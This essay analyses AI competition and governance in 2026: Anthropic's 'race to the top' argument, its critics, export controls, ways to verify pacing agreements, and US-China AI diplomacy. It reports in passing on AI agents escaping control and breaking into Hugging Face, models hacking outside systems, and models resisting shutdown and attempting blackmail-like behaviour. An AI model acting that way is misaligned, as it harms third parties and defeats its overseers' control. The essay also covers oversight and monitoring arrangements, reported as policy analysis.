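Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements about the company's direction. They started Anthropic in 2021. They argued that researchers could properly study the safety of the most capable models only if they had those models. In 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI development.

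Others have since made similar moves. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Anyone who believes they are more careful than the existing developers can use the argument, so somebody will probably use it wrongly. If one more laboratory would do more harm than good, and ten groups each independently have a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the opposite, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65 percent.

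### The race to the top, step by step

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how one careful company could make the whole industry safer:

1. It builds capable AI carefully, which proves that this is possible.
2. It publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them.
3. Good people choose to work there because of its practices, so competitors improve their own. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.
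4. It publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments to oversee the industry.

He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says Anthropic could influence competitors without being first, but that a leading company has more influence. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

A little algebra separates the two ideas. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if another company builds the decisive system, and k the risk if the new company does. The newcomer has a chance w of being the one that builds it. Let t be the amount by which its example lowers the risk from the others, and a the risk it adds by making everyone go faster. Starting the company reduces the total risk when

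w(r − k) + (1 − w)t > a

If r is 20 percent, k is 15 percent, w is 0.3 and t is 2 percentage points, the left side is 1.5 + 1.4, or 2.9 points. The company then does good only if the extra speed adds less than 2.9 points. Building safe AI first relies on the first term, and the race to the top relies on the second. If Amodei is right about leading, a bigger lead raises both t and a, neither of which anyone has measured.

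### What other companies copied

The dates of some well-known cases are at least consistent with companies copying Anthropic.

| What spread | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risks | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Exception for when a competitor is careless | October 2024 | Google DeepMind and Meta, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 |
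| Coding agent for the command line | February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025; Google, June 2025 |

The first two rows support Amodei's view. The third suggests that a loophole can spread as easily as a precaution, and the fourth suggests that competitors match a popular product about as fast as they match a safety practice. Coding agents also help companies automate their own AI research, the development that worries Amodei most.

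A company that acts after another has not necessarily copied it. The group now called METR had worked out the idea behind the frameworks, and the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) provides a clearer example of how timing can mislead. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic had proposed a conditional global pause, but OpenAI had been asking for a similar body since 2023.

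Companies have also retreated from earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that several developers had weakened their safety promises and that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now sought it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. So the practices most likely to spread and last seem to be those that barely slow companies down.

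Technical methods have spread furthest. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. They meant this partly as safety research. The method became a standard way to make language models follow instructions, and it helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. One publication can therefore raise both t and a.

### Do recruits, customers and the public reward good practice?

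Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own experience. When a candidate joins because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since companies compete fiercely for these people, but he names no practice that a competitor adopted for this reason.

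There are worried staff across the industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI. An early count of 1,134 signers included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic's large share fits the claim that its practices attract worried staff. It also suggests a drawback, because an engineer who leaves OpenAI over safety can no longer argue for it there.

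These employees sometimes warn the public about Anthropic itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then publicly backed the warning. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit that its staff can say this, but it has not yet completed the first step on Amodei's list, since the leader of one of its own safety teams sees no concrete plan.

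The evidence from customers is mixed. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of its models, but OpenAI then said its own agreement ruled out the same uses. If Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits made them easier for OpenAI to demand, the race to the top worked, though it harmed Anthropic.

Anthropic has a good record of telling the public about risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists several Anthropic publications with quantitative evidence on extreme risks, and reports that DeepSeek's leaders did not discuss such risks. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, so the institute had little reason to flatter the company.

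However, Anthropic decides how much to reveal. In September, the congressman Greg Casar complained that it had not fully answered most of his questions about security incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) wrote that it had not released the logs he asked for or addressed how often models used inside Anthropic had acted outside their authorised environment. Under securities law, the company gave investors a more detailed warning than he got. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (DMNews, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentioned attempts by models to resist shutdown and behaviour resembling blackmail. A legal duty to disclose also applies to careless companies and does not depend on them following a good example.

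### Did the newcomers speed up their rivals?

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which was founded as a check on Google and made Google move faster. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot that it kept from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and the company announced its own chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories that April. Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

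Anthropic may have contributed to the race even while it was withholding Claude from release. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot.

It is much harder to know what would have happened without these companies. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released its chatbot later than it did, but cheaper chips and better methods were making chatbots easier for anyone to build. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and either argued for caution or helped it move faster. OpenAI and Google would have been competing in either case. Anthropic's effect on the pace was therefore probably small in its first years, and must be larger now that other companies are trying to match its models.

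In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models are capable enough to study, he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the early acceleration did little harm. He may be right about the experiments, but legislators and regulators could also have used the earlier years, and the faster start left them with less time.

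### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the MAIM proposal, directs the center. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

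*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center made some of the charges more specific, saying that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills and had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. If Anthropic did present self-improvement that way, it is hard to reconcile with calling the same process a grave danger.

The complaint about reputation is the most relevant to the case for founding such a company. An openly reckless developer would struggle to hire people who are afraid of AI. If Anthropic's good reputation leads them to help build more powerful models, and leads politicians to believe that the race is being run responsibly, then it makes the danger worse.

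Anthropic announced the February change to its pledges and explained it at length, so the charge that it weakened them "quietly" is unfair. Some signers also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI.

The signers do not give individual reasons, but their known views differ widely. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wants nobody to build superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon founded e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on people being free to share models. Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which represents writers in copyright disputes with AI companies. Hendrycks says they "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

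These people could not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Soares would welcome a halt that would dismay Verdon. Supporters of open models want fewer restrictions, and some of them distrust Anthropic's calls for safety rules. Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban on open-weight models, which the company denies. The statement is therefore good evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it offers no shared alternative.

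Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has separately argued that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the errors and misuse of present models. The race to the top would not fix that, because competitors copying Anthropic would copy its priorities too.

### Who should set the pace?

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the head of the company winning the race should not design the race's rules. He notes that Anthropic prepared to sell shares despite Amodei's worries, and he thinks the company's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and would change if they got in its way. He would rather see the government enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

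Karpf's best example is embedded evaluators, outsiders Anthropic has invited to work inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk may soon want a job at the company. Karpf thinks the arrangement looks more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

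The comparison with Enron is too harsh in one respect. Anthropic has said that it cannot veto its METR evaluators' reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Karpf's main point still holds, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also send them away. Amodei seems to partly agree. His September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he proposed writing that requirement into law. The remaining dispute is about how much influence Anthropic should have over that law.

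Anthropic's other replies are more general. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. DMNews quotes him as saying that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. He has also written that the company would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. These commitments all depend on Anthropic's own judgment, which its critics distrust more than they distrust its motives.

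### What a state has that a movement lacks

A private laboratory has no territory or army, so it influences competitors mainly by example. A competitor that ignores the example may even gain customers.

Anthropic also has to pay for its computers. Unlike a state, it can't raise taxes, so it relies on investors, and in November it sold shares worth $81.3 billion. Those investors cannot easily take control. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports a warning in the company's filing that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. But investors can still decline to buy more shares, and a long pause would hurt most when the company needed money for its next generation of chips. Anthropic is therefore under financial pressure even if investors' votes have no real effect.

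A larger company can absorb a movement's laboratory. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google and then spent years asking for more legal independence, which Google refused in 2021. OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff to Microsoft over a single weekend.

A government can also overrule a safety-focused company, as Washington did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic switch off its best models. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation. A state that wants a careful AI programme does not face this problem at home, though a new government may reverse the programme.

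Stopping should be easier for a company than for a state. If Anthropic stopped building AI, it would lose its business, but it would not leave a population undefended. Amodei says he will keep building because authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, which is much how a government would reason. Officials in Beijing have little reason to distinguish his company from the rest of the American effort, especially since he supports export controls against China. If the United States took over Anthropic's models in a crisis, people who had never joined the movement would decide which of its precautions to keep.

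## What can a government do instead of matching a rival?

A government that fears a rival's AI can pass laws, restrict exports, use spies and negotiate with other governments. These powers give it at least six alternatives to matching the rival, and their success depends on very different conditions.

| Option | What the rival must do | What somebody must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
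| Defence against hostile AI | Nothing | Whether the country's own systems hold up | May fail against much better AI |
| Export controls | Nothing, but allies must help | Where chips and chipmaking machines go | May push the rival to race |
| Joint safety research | Share some findings | Very little | Slows nobody down |
| Verified limit on pace | Accept the same limit | How each side uses its chips | The tools for checking are immature |
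| Moratorium | Stop as well | Whether anyone is still training large models | Gives up AI's benefits and rewards cheats |
| Shared international project | Give up its own project | Whether members have secret projects | Slow to set up, and somebody must control it |

### Defending without a race

Most cyberattacks need a flaw in the victim's software, so a country can protect itself by finding and repairing flaws first. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes two large programmes. One would give AI tools and free computing power to the defenders of critical infrastructure so they can repair open-source software. The other would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of common security flaws. China uses much of the same open-source software, so these repairs would protect it too and should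 not alarm it much.

Defenders need early access to very good models, but they do not need to own them. In August the institute estimated that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months and that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months. A defender who gets the best American model on its first day would have about eight months to fix the flaws it finds. The defender may have less time, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks only five months after the first American model could.

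Biological defence is harder. The Institute for Progress argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, which AI cannot supply quickly. A government doesn't need a frontier model to follow the institute's recommendations, which include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators, and spending $80 million a year on a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers.

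Defences also work against AI that nobody controls. Better security at Hugging Face would have made the break-in harder for OpenAI's escaped agents, whatever their motives. But these defences might not stop a superintelligence, so people who expect one soon will want to slow its development.

### Slowing the rival with export controls

Export controls target computing power, the resource that China finds hardest to replace. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing power but "meaningfully lags only on compute". Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

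According to the Institute for Progress, controls on chipmaking machines have helped the United States produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Its advantage in the computing power that each country can actually use is only about tenfold, because China also gets American technology in other ways:

- buying Nvidia's H200 chips under licence
- smuggling better ones
- having foreign factories make chips for front companies
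- renting chips in other countries

The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The institute estimates that the American lead is eight months and thinks closing these gaps would add several more. According to an American industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models could add about another seven months. In the best case, the institute expects a lead of more than two years.

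Some people want this lead so that the United States can afford to slow down. If the leader works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month. In general, a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − f) months

where f is the leader's speed as a share of its rival's. At half speed, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months. The leader makes eight months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains eight extra months for safety work. A three-month lead lasts only six months, and a two-year lead lasts four years. These figures are probably a little pessimistic, because a rival that copies the leader will also slow down when there is less to copy.

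Anthropic describes a future in which tighter controls give democracies "a commanding lead" by 2028. A government could use that lead to go faster just as easily as to slow down, and Chinese officials have little reason to assume it wouldn't go faster.

The controls can therefore provoke the race they are meant to win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. One likely reaction is already visible. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the controls will stop working. Any agreement will also be harder to verify, because American sales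 records will no longer show how many chips China has.

### Agreeing to go slower

Joint safety research is the easiest thing to agree on, since each side can benefit from the other's published papers without inspecting its laboratories. American and Chinese companies set some precedent when they signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Institute for Progress now wants the two governments to write common guidelines for AI that automates AI research. But each side would probably leave out of any shared research the findings that also made models more capable, and if the race continued at full speed, developers might have no time to apply what they learned.

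A limit on pace would address that directly. The institute suggests that governments identify the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed one would move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research. Models might still improve faster than they do today, and the chips would keep earning money, so companies would lose less than under a ban. The drawback is that the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

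A moratorium on training larger models would be simpler to police, because inspectors who found a very large training run would not have to determine its purpose. The Institute for Progress warns that, without better tools, a limit on pace could turn into a pause, since governments could enforce it only through sweeping inspections or by shutting down data centres. MIRI would welcome a halt, but Amodei objects that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

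That objection applies most strongly to a moratorium in only one country. Fourteen US states are considering a halt to new data centres, and New York has paused permits for the largest ones. Such measures could slow American developers without restricting China. They would also delay access to chips that hospitals or network defenders could use.

In a shared international project, governments would build advanced AI together and give up their own programmes. It would need all the checks that a moratorium needs, because any member could run a secret project. Members would also have to agree on who controls the AI they build. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

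Shared projects are also slow. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed cooperation on fusion energy in 1985, the partners signed the agreement to build the ITER reactor in 2006, and they are still building it. A group of democracies could presumably move faster, but China would see their project as another competitor.

### What could inspectors count?

Inspectors can count things that are large, expensive or rare. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government could keep a register of who buys them. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to have location verification. Satellites can photograph data centres, and infrared sensors can detect their heat. Power use is another clue, since a forecast cited by the Institute for Progress says a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce.

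It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. The institute describes four methods:

- **Meters** record a data centre's power use and a few other signals, from which inspectors infer the type of work.
- **Secure hardware** inside the chips confirms specific facts about their use without revealing anything else.
- **Spot checks** re-run a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
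- **AI inspectors** read confidential records, report only whether the owner has kept the agreement, and then erase their memory.

Spot checks work well against large violations but less well against small ones. If an owner misreports 1 percent of its jobs, inspectors who re-run 300 jobs chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If it misreports 0.1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent. Power meters can often distinguish training from serving customers, but reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Using an AI as the inspector would require both governments to trust the same AI, which would be difficult because developers cannot fully trust even their own.

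None of these tools is ready. The institute reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes contests in which teams make mock agreements about small clusters of chips, with prizes for teams that cheat undetected or catch others cheating.

Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on chips. The institute says the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 4 to 14 gigawatts today would need 40 to 140 megawatts two years later, and a site that size is easy to mistake for an ordinary data centre. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller sites.

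Hidden sites are the other gap, because meters and spot checks work only at sites inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would have to search for the rest by tracking chip shipments, recruiting informants and studying satellite images. A government would also have to use these methods to check an agreement reached before the new tools were ready.

The first nuclear test ban shows how a treaty can work around gaps in verification. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small ones from earthquakes. An early AI treaty might likewise cover the largest data centres and leave out algorithms. That would be useful, but work on algorithms could continue, as underground nuclear tests did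 for decades.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn some things that satellite images can't show, including whether AI was designing its own successor, whether the company had skipped a test, and whether a new training method had made a chip limit obsolete. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development.

Evaluators placed inside AI companies work best between companies that already trust them. An American evaluator inside Anthropic gives the Chinese government little assurance, and China and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's nationals read their companies' research. The two sides could use evaluators from a third country, but these evaluators would still learn secrets worth stealing. Evaluators also cannot report on a laboratory whose existence is kept secret from them.

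### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei put evaluators at the centre of a three-step plan on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do as a group. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet, with damage possibly in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The steps, which need not happen strictly in order, are:

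1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step needs government support because competition law generally bars competing companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

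The plan also depends on export controls. Amodei wants the US government to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Some critics think the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that pacing threatens both. China is ahead in open models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Embedded evaluators can work with open-weight models, but owners of these models couldn't follow a rule requiring them to be able to withdraw a dangerous one, because nobody can recall a file that other people have copied.

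Chinese critics have the opposite complaint. As Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that the United States is seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Leavy's worry about speed applies mainly to the second step, since evaluators alone should not slow a company much. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink by six months. Stopping China from training on American models' answers might add back about seven months, if the industry estimate is right. The United States could then slow down for a year and keep roughly the same lead.

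Xiang's objection is harder to answer, because the controls that make the second step feasible also make the third less likely. The United States could relax particular controls in exchange for inspections, which would give China a reason to accept the inspections. But Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it negotiates, so it is unclear what China would gain by agreeing.

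### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because the two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so it has better support than some later claims. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

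The channel could be valuable even without any limit on AI. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's report *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

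On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord at the White House with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members

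The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). An outside auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously, but under the accord a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor.

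In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He may have meant he would accept a hotline but not shared rules, which would fit what Kratsios had written. Still, Chinese officials could reasonably have wondered how long American interest in the dialogue would last.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. He also said they would work out joint safety measures, according to the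 Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Yet on the day of the meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews reported.

The most specific result concerns military decisions that use AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in them, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The word "major" could exclude many cyberattacks and drone strikes. Outsiders also can't see whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation before approving it.

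The understandings with China are political promises, and neither government has announced inspections to check them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The strongest legal restrictions on AI between the two countries are the American chip controls, which China did not agree to.

### What a government can do alone

Some measures reduce risk even if the rival ignores them. Fixing security flaws in software and preparing for epidemics are the clearest cases, since they also help against criminals, natural diseases and AI that its owners no longer control. A government can do both even if its country has no frontier AI developer.

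Countries that do have frontier developers can make a domestic accident less likely. They can require companies to report serious incidents, protect staff who raise concerns and employ enough experts to understand the reports. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It also recommends a secure data centre for the most sensitive models, which RAND estimates would cost between $277 million and $345 million. Together with the early-warning system for pathogens, these would cost about half a billion dollars in the first year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than twice that per day on capital projects in 2025.

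Protecting models from theft is especially useful, because theft can eliminate a lead at once and give a dangerous system to people who are less careful with it. Better security may worry a rival that had counted on stealing the model, but much less than a larger programme would.

A government should also decide in advance how it will respond to a dangerous model. The United States had no good procedure in June, when its order took Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days, as Rasser recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). With tested rules, officials might have restricted one dangerous ability or asked for closer monitoring instead. Such rules would also let a government slow its own developers for a few weeks after an accident. A country with even a short lead could do this without falling behind its rival.

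Finally, a government can develop ways to verify an agreement before it has one. American researchers were working on ways to detect distant nuclear tests years before the 1963 test ban treaty. The Institute for Progress proposes a pilot data centre whose owner could prove what its chips were doing without exposing secrets. The United States could use the technology to check its own companies even if China never signed anything. Chinese engineers would also have a working example to test and try to fool if China became interested.
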